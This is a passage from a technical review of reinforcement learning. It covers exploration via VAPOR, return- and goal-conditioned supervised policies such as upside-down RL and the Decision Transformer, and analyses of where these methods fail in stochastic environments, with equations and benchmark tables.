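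The remedy is to compute the probability that an action is optimal given that the agent's earlier actions were optimal. Moving right at the start is optimal only if the last state is worth 1, in which case the agent should keep moving right. An agent that uses these conditional probabilities flips a coin once and reaches the end in two episodes on average. Thompson sampling does the same because it commits to one sampled environment for a whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average behaviour equals the posterior probability of each state and action lying on the optimal path.

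This probability is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it. Their method, VAPOR, chooses the visiting probabilities $\lambda(s,a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\Big[\bar r(s,a) + \sigma(s,a) \sqrt{-2 \log \lambda(s,a)}\Big],$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward. The sum runs over all steps, and the visiting probabilities must be ones that some policy could produce. The problem is concave, so it has no false peaks for an optimiser to get stuck on. The square root gives rarely visited pairs a larger bonus, but only where uncertainty remains. In the ten-action counterexample, $\sigma$ is 2 for action 2 and 0 for the others, and the solution tries action 2 with probability 0.44. That is close to the true probability of one half that action 2 is the best, and it would be the same with a thousand alternatives.

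K-learning corresponds roughly to the special case with one temperature for all states and actions, whereas VAPOR in effect sets a separate temperature for each. When the uncertainty disappears, the bonus disappears too, and the objective becomes expected return. In the two-action example, an agent that already knows the averages would therefore set $q = 1$ and earn 0.7, although the gamble is still just as random.

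Under standard assumptions, VAPOR's total regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $L\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for runs of length $L$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions. This is within a factor of $\sqrt{L}$ of the best possible guarantee. On large DeepSea grids, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks needed about half as much experience as an ordinary policy-gradient agent to reach that agent's peak score. Adding a fixed entropy bonus to the ordinary agent reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.5. The simplified version estimates uncertainty from disagreement within a group of reward predictors, so the Atari result also depends on the quality of those estimates.

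### Planning with a given model

A defender of the framework can reply that it is a method of control. It computes good behaviour for a known or sampled model of the environment, and another method must supply that model and track its uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the inference as "computation, not statistical inference". *Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the framework does not handle uncertainty about the environment and that exploration needs additional methods. Watson and colleagues see it as a complement to a dynamics model learned from data. Even O'Donoghue and colleagues accept the connection between inference and control for known systems, but they object to extending it to systems the agent doesn't know.

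This reply answers the criticism of the mathematics, but Levine's tutorial presents the framework as useful for more than planning. It treats the dynamics as generally unknown and lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the benefits. Random variation in actions is enough exploration for many tasks, and O'Donoghue and colleagues agree that algorithms from the framework can do extremely well on them. But random variation is inadequate when the agent has to try one particular unfamiliar action, or a long sequence of them.

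An agent explores much more often when it plans in a sampled model. Suppose an agent in the ten-action problem draws one of the two possible environments before each round and plans in it by control as inference, at a temperature of 0.2. If it draws the environment in which action 2 gives a reward of 2, it chooses that action 94% of the time. It therefore tries action 2 in about 47% of first rounds, compared with one in 1,300 when it plans with the average reward.

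The model itself can also include uncertainty. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) applies control as inference to a bandit in which each option's payoff depends on a hidden state that drifts over time. The agent conditions on all its future choices being optimal. This raises the probability of hidden states that would make those choices optimal, so the agent prefers the corresponding options. The posterior therefore leads the agent to explore without an added bonus. The agent can also score each option separately, whereas the exact solution depends on the hidden states of all the options at once.

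## Policies conditioned on a desired return, 2019 to 2021

Weighted imitation learns little from a bad run, because a low return means a small weight. But a run that earns 3 points still shows how to earn 3 points, just as a driver who misses the turning for York and ends up in Leeds has shown how to drive to Leeds. If the policy takes the outcome as an input, every recorded action is a correct training target for the outcome that followed it, and supervised learning can use all of them at full weight.

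Four papers from 2019 build on this idea. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber) proposes giving the policy commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". The method is called upside down because the policy predicts an action from a return, whereas an action-value function predicts a return from an action. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues) turns the proposal into a working algorithm. It quotes a 2004 statement by Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich about converting reinforcement learning entirely into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine) presents a similar method, developed independently, and *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues) uses the state an agent reached in place of the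 reward it earned.

### From recorded runs to a policy

With a fixed dataset, the basic method has three steps.

1. Label every recorded action with the return-to-go, $\hat R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}$, which is the reward the agent collected from that step to the end of the run.
2. Fit a policy that sees both the state and this label, by minimising the log loss $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t)$.
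3. To use the policy, give it a high target return. After each action, subtract the reward received from the target and continue.

If the policy is flexible enough, its probability for an action is the share of recorded visits to state $s$ that led to a return of $R$ in which the agent took that action. Srivastava and colleagues also give the policy the number of steps left as an input.

Kumar and colleagues derive the method from the constrained problem behind relative entropy policy search, whose solution multiplies the probability of each run by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its return and $\beta$ the temperature. Runs with the same return all get the same factor, so the solution splits into two parts:

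$$p^*(\tau \mid R) = \mu(\tau \mid R), \qquad p^*(R) \propto \mu(R)\, e^{R/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of runs in the data. The left-hand equation calls for plain imitation of the runs that had a given return. The exponential affects only the choice of target, so no example loses weight during training.

The method works on this small deterministic problem. An agent first goes left for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of 1. It then chooses between rewards of 3 and 0 if it went left, and between 1.5 and 0.5 if it went right. The behaviour policy makes every choice at random, so the data contain four kinds of run in equal numbers.

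| First move | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With a target of 3, the policy goes left, because every run with that return began that way. It receives no reward there, so the target stays at 3, and it then picks the action with a reward of 3. With a target of 2.5, it goes right, the target falls to 1.5, and it picks the action with a reward of 1.5.

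Going left looks worse than going right in these data, with an average return of 1.5 against 2. One round of reward-weighted regression therefore lowers the probability of going left to 0.43, and a second round, on fresh data, only brings it back to 0.5. Conditioning on the desired return finds the best run immediately, using only the original data.

The argument extends to any deterministic problem with exact fitting. If the policy picks an action that some recorded run took in this state before earning the target, then the action leads to the same reward and the same next state as it did in that run. The run also shows that the reduced target is achievable from there. Repeating this to the end gives exactly the return requested, provided that some recorded run achieved it from the starting state. In the two-action example, if the gamble always paid its average of 0.4, asking for 0.7 would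 give $q = 1$. (The real gamble pays at random, and then the argument fails.)

### Asking for more than before

The table above has no examples for a target of 4. A neural network will still output some action for that target, and the online versions of the method rely on such outputs sometimes being an improvement. Srivastava and colleagues begin with episodes of random actions and train the policy on a buffer that holds the best episodes so far. They then compute the mean and standard deviation of the returns of the highest-scoring episodes in the buffer, and set a target between the mean and one standard deviation above it. They add the new episodes to the buffer, labelled with the returns actually earned, and repeat the cycle. Kumar and colleagues similarly draw targets from a distribution that moves up with the best returns so far. They admit that the policy may or may not generalise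 to higher returns, and expect exploration to be a major difficulty.

Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with standard algorithms over 20 runs per task. On a lunar-landing game, it performed about as well as a value-learning method but worse than a policy-gradient one. It beat both at dodging fireballs in the video game Doom, and it beat PPO on a simulated swimmer. It learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly, and some runs never learned. The trained lunar lander responded to its commands, with a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained returns.

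Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply appended the target to the state. They and Kumar and colleagues both did better with networks that multiply other signals by the target, which gives the target more influence on the output.

Kumar and colleagues conditioned policies on either the return or the advantage. The advantage version was substantially better on all four of their tasks and roughly matched PPO. The return version was about as good as reward-weighted regression, and on fixed datasets it did no better than behaviour cloning. Adding exponential weights to the training examples improved both versions, and the advantage version then matched advantage-weighted regression. They concluded that the best existing algorithms still performed much better.

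### Goals in place of returns

Ghosh and colleagues label each action with a state that the agent reached later in the run and the number of steps it took to get there. The agent tries to reach a goal, relabels the run with the states it actually reached, learns to imitate the relabeled run, and tries again. Each action can be paired with any later state, so a run of 50 steps gives over a thousand examples.

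The objective is the probability of being at the goal on the last step, so a run that wanders and arrives only at the last moment is still a perfect demonstration. If the objective were to arrive as early as possible, the same run would be a poor demonstration, even after relabelling.

For deterministic environments, they prove the kind of guarantee that a useful reduction needs. If the behaviour policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action, and the learned policy is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect supervised solution in every state, then the learned policy's probability of success is within $\epsilon T$ of the best possible, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is at most 0.05 below the best possible. A low average loss on the data doesn't ensure that the policy is within $\epsilon$ in every state, because it could still be far off in states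 that the data rarely include.

Their result for environments in general is weaker:

$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ J_{\text{sup}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C,$$

where $J_{\text{sup}}$ is the log-likelihood of the relabelled data, $C$ does not depend on $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With 50 steps, changing the policy by $\alpha = 0.01$ already costs 0.98, almost the whole range of a probability. The bound therefore says little about a policy that has changed much since it collected its data.

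The method was tested on five simulated tasks. It clearly beat PPO and a value-learning method at pushing an object and turning a valve with a robotic claw, but PPO was slightly better at opening a door. Learning was much slower when a fixed policy collected all the data.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The input is a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions,

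$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots,$$

cut off after the most recent 20 to 50 steps in most of their experiments. The network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. In the game Pong, Chen and colleagues started with a target of 20, which means winning by 20 points. Each point the player wins lowers the target by 1, and each point it loses raises the target by 1.

They first tried a deterministic problem, finding the shortest path through a network of 20 nodes. The training data were 1,000 random walks. Here the model also predicted the return, and they tilted its predictions towards short paths so that nobody had to supply the right target. The paths it produced were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them appeared in no training run. (Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the difficulty of combining parts of different runs as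 the Decision Transformer's central limitation.)

The main tests used fixed datasets from Atari games and from D4RL, a benchmark that includes simulated robots learning to run or hop. The main competing method was conservative Q-learning, which estimates action values but is designed to keep them low for actions missing from the data. In the table, a score of 100 matches the performance of a professional player on Atari and an expert policy on D4RL. The D4RL rows are averages over three robots.

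| Data | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL, one mediocre policy | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| D4RL, a policy's whole training history | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| D4RL, mediocre and expert policies | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |

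Conditioning on return helped most when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. When all the data came from a single mediocre policy, conditioning gave no improvement over plain imitation.

The Decision Transformer's lead over conservative Q-learning disappeared in a later comparison. Chen and colleagues had copied the conservative Q-learning scores from that method's original paper, which used an earlier version of the D4RL datasets. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, reran conservative Q-learning on the corrected version, where it averaged 80.6 over the nine robot datasets, against 74.7 for the Decision Transformer.

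The advantage was more convincing when rewards came late. Value-learning methods usually update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, so the effect of a reward spreads back one step at a time. A return label attaches the final outcome to every earlier action. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each run, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0 on one robot dataset, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key in one room to be rewarded at a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%.

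But imitating only the successful runs did as well as the Decision Transformer on the key task, with a 95.1% success rate. On D4RL, cloning the best 10% of the data also gave scores close to the Decision Transformer's. On Atari, where data were scarce, the same filter left too little to learn from, and cloning scored only 28.5 on Breakout. The Decision Transformer did benefit there from training on runs unlike the ones it had to produce.

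### What the transformer contributed

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network of two hidden layers, whose only inputs are the current state and a target, either an average future reward or a goal state. The table gives their average scores on twelve robot locomotion datasets, six datasets from three mazes, and three from a simulated kitchen, where a robot must do several tasks in turn, such as opening a microwave and then flipping a switch.

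| Method | Locomotion | Mazes | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Imitation of the best runs | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | – |
| Two-layer network, reward target | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Two-layer network, goal target | – | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning, rerun | 63.0 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning, published | – | 50.6 | 48.2 |

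The small network nearly matched the transformer on locomotion and beat it in the mazes. The choice of target made a much larger difference than the choice of network. In the kitchen, the score rose from 1.0 to 54.0 when the target was a goal state instead of a return, perhaps because a location or an arrangement of objects gives the network more information than a number. The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods, since using a goal state requires the designer to know which state earns the reward.

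Wider networks generally did better, which makes sense for a policy that has to represent bad behaviour as well as good. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The supervised loss was a poor basis for choosing network width and dropout. In the kitchen environment, settings with almost the same loss on held-out data had returns that differed by up to a factor of 1.4.

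The network's return didn't always match its target, either. For a walking robot whose data came from one mediocre and one expert policy, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network could imitate either policy but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues therefore tuned the target for each task, which requires running the policy in the environment.

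They also trained on purely random data for the five tasks of Ghosh and colleagues and averaged 62% success, compared with 58% for the original method, which collects data repeatedly. They took this as a sign that collecting new data may be unnecessary. But the whole gain came from the door task, where success rose from 28% to 95.8%. The original method did better on the other four tasks.

The transformer's memory can still be useful. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a single step, the score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, found that it helps to remember earlier states and actions but not earlier targets. The difference between two successive targets is just a reward that the agent has already received. Their version uses only the latest target and outperforms the original on D4RL.

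### The case for replacing value estimation

Chen and colleagues presented their work as a test of whether sequence modelling could be a "replacement" for conventional reinforcement learning, and concluded that it could match or beat strong methods without estimating values. Emmons and colleagues also judged supervised learning competitive in every group of tasks they tried. They noted an exception for data from random policies, where conservative Q-learning averaged 10.1 on locomotion and their method averaged 3.8.

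Most of this evidence came from nearly deterministic environments. The simulated robots follow fixed equations of motion, so an action in a given state always has the same result, and the main source of randomness is the starting position. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that in a random environment, a relabelled run shows only that its actions *can* produce the outcome. They suggest that the method copes with mild randomness because the agent sees where it ended up and can adjust.

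The method had not entirely eliminated value estimation. Kumar and colleagues' stronger version needs a value function to compute advantages. Schmidhuber's original proposal includes a modification for random environments that labels actions with expected rewards instead of received rewards. If the next state is also random, he suggests computing those expectations by dynamic programming, the basis of conventional value estimation.

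## Where conditioning on returns fails, results since 2021

Since 2021, several groups have worked out what return-conditioned policies learn when outcomes are uncertain, which early tests had hardly examined. They found errors that no amount of data removes, and some failures that occur even without randomness.

### What unlimited data teach the policy

With unlimited data and an exact fit, the policy reproduces how often each action occurred in the recorded runs that earned the requested return $R$ from state $s$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, apply Bayes' rule to these frequencies:

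$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \mu(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\mu(R \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(R \mid s)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, and $P_\mu(R \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it earns $R$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The trained policy is therefore the behaviour policy with each action reweighted by the probability that it leads to the requested return. Reward-weighted regression also reweights the behaviour policy, but it uses each action's average return. This formula uses the probability of a single return, so an action's other possible returns do not affect its weight.

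In the two-action example, the safe action never gives a return of 1, so every run with that return comes from the gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore always gambles, and its average return is 0.4, below the behaviour policy's 0.55.

| Requested return | Probability of safe | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 or more | 0.71 | 0.61 |

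The last row amounts to imitating the best 70 of the typical hundred runs. Requesting a return of exactly 0.7 gives the best policy, but users normally request the highest return in the data or slightly more. To learn that 0.7 is better, they would have to try both requests in the environment or do value estimation by comparing the average payoffs of the two actions.

In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the error can't be blamed on the target, as it could be when gambling was the only way to earn 1. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and both give 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy chooses the better action only 10% of the time, so successful runs come from the two actions equally often ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$). With a target of 1, the policy picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, although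 always picking the better action would earn 0.9. With a target of 0, it picks the better action about 1% of the time. The data contain no other returns, so no target removes the error.

### From a requested return to a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three assumptions, for runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1:

- From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
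- Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The target falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

The average requested return then exceeds the policy's expected return by at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2.$$

If nothing after the starting state is random, $\epsilon$ is zero, and conditioning on the best achievable return gives an optimal policy, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes earns that return. A little randomness weakens this guarantee quickly. For ten steps, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the requested return occurs in only 1% of runs, the bound exceeds 10 and is uninformative.

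The division by $\alpha$ is necessary. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 in one run out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour policy chooses each action half the time. This environment is almost deterministic, but a return of 1 occurs in only one run out of 200. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, so its expected return is 0.01.

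These results assume a perfect fit. For a network with some remaining supervised loss, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_R) - J(\hat\pi_R) \ \le\ \frac{C}{\alpha}\, H^2 \sqrt{2L},$$

where $\pi_R$ is the perfectly fitted policy and $\hat\pi_R$ the learned one. $L$ is the amount by which the average log loss exceeds its minimum, and $C$ limits how much more often $\pi_R$ visits any state than the behaviour policy does. The requested return must now have probability at least $\alpha$ in every state. This is a reduction in the useful sense, since a small supervised loss implies a small loss of return. It also improves on the guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues, which required the learned policy to be accurate in every state, because $L$ is an average over the data.

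But the bound is useful only when the excess loss is very small. With ten steps, $C = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, guaranteeing a return within 0.28 of the perfectly fitted policy's requires an excess loss of $10^{-8}$. The part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. The bound also compares the learned policy only with the perfectly fitted one, which earns just 0.4 in the two-action example with a target of 1.

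### Failures in deterministic environments

Because $\alpha$ appears in both bounds, rare returns are a problem even in deterministic environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the first move leads to one of two rooms. In room A, the right action earns a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. In room B, the right action earns 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy chooses it half the time. In both rooms, one wrong action ends all further rewards.

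Room A is better for an agent that acts well. But a return of 3 takes three right actions in room A, which has probability 0.001, or six in room B, which has probability 0.016. With a target of 3, the policy therefore chooses room B over room A by about 16 to 1. The return in room B is at most about $H/2$, so the policy is more likely to choose room A only if the target is larger than that, and such a return occurs at most once in $10^{H/2}$ runs. With 20 steps per run, collecting one such return takes about ten billion runs. A value-learning method needs only enough examples of each action to learn its reward and next state, from which it can calculate the value of each room.

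They found a similar effect in a simulation of a small mass moving in a plane. A goal region gave a reward of 1 per step, a ring around it gave $-1$, and the data came from random walks. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so high returns were very rare, and return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, these policies did well, although a value-learning method called IQL did better.

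Another difficulty is stitching, which means combining good parts of different runs. Suppose some recorded runs start in York and others in Hull. All the runs from Hull pass through Leeds, turn towards a prize and earn 1. Half of the runs from York also reach Leeds but then take the wrong turning, and the other half go elsewhere, so all the runs from York earn 0. No recorded run goes from York to the prize, although the data contain both parts of the route.

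A target of 1 is undefined in York, because no run from York earned 1. A target of 0 takes the agent to Leeds half the time, but there the target is still 0, so it takes the wrong turning. It would do better if the target rose to 1 on arrival in Leeds, which breaks the rule of subtracting rewards. Even this would not help a Decision Transformer that remembers the whole journey, since no run with York in its history ever took the right turning. (Chen and colleagues' shortest-path test also involved combining walks, but in random walks the next step depends only on the current position, so any combination could have occurred in the data.)

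In a simulated version of this problem, a small network that saw only the current state did almost as well as value-learning methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. But the small network succeeded mainly by following the most common behaviour until it reached a state from which the data led to the goal. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added runs to the data that went in another direction from the start, the small network failed too.

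The same pattern appeared on D4RL, where value-learning methods were better on most of the datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, especially in mazes where the agent had to combine runs. The Decision Transformer was best on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. Those runs were already good but covered few states, and value learning can be unstable on such data.

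### Goals that do not depend on luck

To deal with random outcomes, one can change what the policy is conditioned on. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, derive a condition that a goal must meet. Let $z$ be a label computed from a whole run, such as its return. A policy trained on these labels can reliably achieve a goal $z$ if and only if

$$P_\mu(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P_\mu(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

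In other words, once we know what the agent has seen and done so far, the label must not help us predict what the environment does next. Returns fail this test in the two-action example, because a gamble normally wins 40% of the time but always wins when its label is 1.

Labelling each run with the average return of its behaviour can pass the test. If every safe run is labelled 0.7 and every gamble 0.4, whether or not it won, then the highest available target selects the safe action and earns 0.7. In this example we can group the runs by action, but in longer problems we have to decide which runs count as the same behaviour. ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, learns the groups in three stages.

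1. One network assigns each run to a group, and another uses the group to predict the next state. The first network's training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help the second network.
2. A regression estimates the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict actions from the state and this average.

ESPER was tested on three tasks with random outcomes. In the gambling task, the first action always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but averages $-2.5$, and the third has an even lower average. Each action appears in a third of the data, so a policy that fits the data perfectly and is conditioned on a return of 1 takes the second action in a third of its runs and earns $-0.17$ on average. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of leaving the rightmost column alone. Some of the data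 come from a player who always uses that column and so wins only when the opponent leaves it alone. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent earns 1 if it makes a 128 tile. The highest possible expected return is 1 in all three tasks.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
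| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The ESPER paper is inconsistent about return conditioning in Connect Four. Its results table gives 0.8, but the discussion says the average return never exceeded 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER scores higher than either figure. In the game 2048, return conditioning did no better when trained on all five million steps of the data instead of 5% of them, which is what one would expect if the error comes from the objective.

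ESPER's last two stages are ordinary supervised learning. The first is more complicated because it trains two networks against each other, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The first stage also requires a reasonably good model of the environment, which return conditioning does not need.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, raise two further objections. ESPER does not allow for randomness in the rewards themselves, and it gives the same label to two very different behaviours if their average returns happen to be equal. Their own method learns a label $z$ and conditions the policy on it directly. It minimises the usual log loss under the constraints

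$$I(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is everything up to and including the current state. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Thus $z$ may contain information about the agent's future actions but none about the luck that follows them. Earlier methods had penalised all information about the future. A strong penalty of that kind makes $z$ useless for selecting behaviour, and a weak one lets luck back in.

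To use the policy, one samples many values of $z$, estimates the expected return of each with a value function $V(z)$, and keeps the value with the highest estimate. If the constraints hold exactly, the data match the environment, and the networks fit perfectly, then $V(z)$ equals the return the policy earns. In the two-action example, $z$ can distinguish safe runs from gambles but not wins from losses, so the estimates are 0.7 for safe and 0.4 for the gamble, and the procedure chooses safe.

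Yang and colleagues tested the earlier problem in which no requested return works, using 1,000 samples and several probabilities. Their method came close to the best possible reward at every probability, while neither return conditioning nor imitation of the successful runs favored one action over another. In FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways, the Decision Transformer did about as well as their method when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, the Decision Transformer did hardly better than plain imitation, but their method still learned reasonable policies.

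They also found that Paster and colleagues' condition requires a policy that remembers its earlier actions. For example, if an agent makes two yes-or-no choices in a row and one group contains the runs "yes, yes" and "no, no", a policy that sees only the current state and the group will make each choice at random. Half its runs will then be "yes, no" or "no, yes", which never occur in that group. Yang and colleagues' guarantee concerns only the average return, so it also holds for policies without memory, as long as rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action.

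The policy still learns by imitation, but enforcing the constraints requires another network trained against the main one, and choosing $z$ requires a value function. That value function is fit by regression on observed returns, which avoids the repeated updates of one estimate toward another that make value learning unstable. The method also doesn't solve the stitching problem.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

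A recorded run can also reveal what the person who produced it knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from recordings that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

The model is a perfect predictor. If the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. But if the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

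Let $\theta$ be the hidden location of the prize, $a$ the choice and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating on an action are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The left-hand formula is right for the expert's actions. Its extra factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is the probability that someone who knew the hidden fact $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. The right-hand formula is for actions that the model chose itself. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, an action that does not depend on $\theta$, so the choice is not evidence about $\theta$, though the model can still learn from the result.

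In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it counts that choice as six times as likely if machine 3 is the best. Playing machine 3 and losing therefore doubles the model's odds that it is the best machine, compared with any other. In three sample runs, the model settled on a wrong machine twice. In three runs where it treated its actions as interventions, which is a form of Thompson sampling, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one.

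Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on a desired return causes the same problem, because the user chooses the target without knowing the hidden facts. For example, most fast journeys in a driving dataset might have been on empty roads. A model conditioned on a fast journey will then predict the actions of someone on an empty road, whatever the traffic. This resembles the error of exact inference in control, except that the request changes the probability the model assigns to an existing fact instead of a future chance event.

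The problem disappears if the model can see the relevant fact, such as the traffic, and the problem may be small if observations reveal that fact quickly. For other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model takes its own action and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. The loss is the negative log-probability the model gave to the expert's action. This is still a supervised loss, but it requires an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. In a fixed dataset, the rest of a recorded run no longer applies once the model departs from it. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such a dataset as an open problem.

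A language model's actions are the words it generates, and its observations are the user's words. If the model conditions on both in the same way, its own earlier answer can count as evidence that the answer is true.

### What happens when training repeats

Upside-down reinforcement learning normally repeats its training cycle, and one might hope that later rounds correct the errors of the first. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, show that they may not. They study a version in which the target is a goal state $g$. When one step remains, each exact round gives

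$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, g) \ \propto\ \bar\pi_n(a \mid s)\, P(g \mid s, a),$$

where $\bar\pi_n$ is the previous policy averaged over all the goals it was pursuing. Reward-weighted regression has almost the same update, but it starts each round from the policy that the last round produced, so its improvements accumulate. Here the averaging mixes together behaviour for different goals, and much of the improvement for each goal is lost.

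Their example has two goals and two actions. Each action leads to its own goal with probability $p$ and to the other goal with probability $1-p$. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested goal and succeeds with probability $p$. If the learner pursues both goals equally often and starts from a random policy, the average policy takes each action half the time. The updated policy therefore chooses the matching action with probability $p$, and further updates don't change it. With $p = 0.6$, this policy succeeds $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time instead of 60%.

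Starting from the best policy doesn't help. It also takes each action half the time when averaged over the goals, so one round of training reduces its success rate from 60% to 52%. Reward-weighted regression, applied to each goal separately, would multiply the odds of the matching action by 1.5 per round and approach the best policy. "Diverge" in the paper's title is slightly misleading, since the policy in this example stops changing after one round, though it is suboptimal. Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that the procedure cannot converge to an optimal policy if, in some state with one step left, two goals require different actions but every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

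In a deterministic environment, by contrast, the procedure finds an optimal policy. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy is still nearly optimal when the environment is sufficiently close to deterministic, and gives the first explicit estimates of the error. In the two-goal example with $p = 0.99$, the policy succeeds 98.0% of the time, compared with a best possible 99%.

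Their results concern stability, meaning that a small change in the environment's probabilities has only a small effect on what the procedure learns. Near a deterministic environment, the probability of reaching the goal is stable after any fixed number of rounds, but near some random environments an arbitrarily small change can make it jump. For an unlimited number of rounds, they prove stability near deterministic environments in two special cases, one of which requires the optimal policy to be unique. They also have a general result for a modified procedure that mixes some random actions into the policy after every round, much as the online Decision Transformer does. All these results assume a finite number of states and exact fitting.

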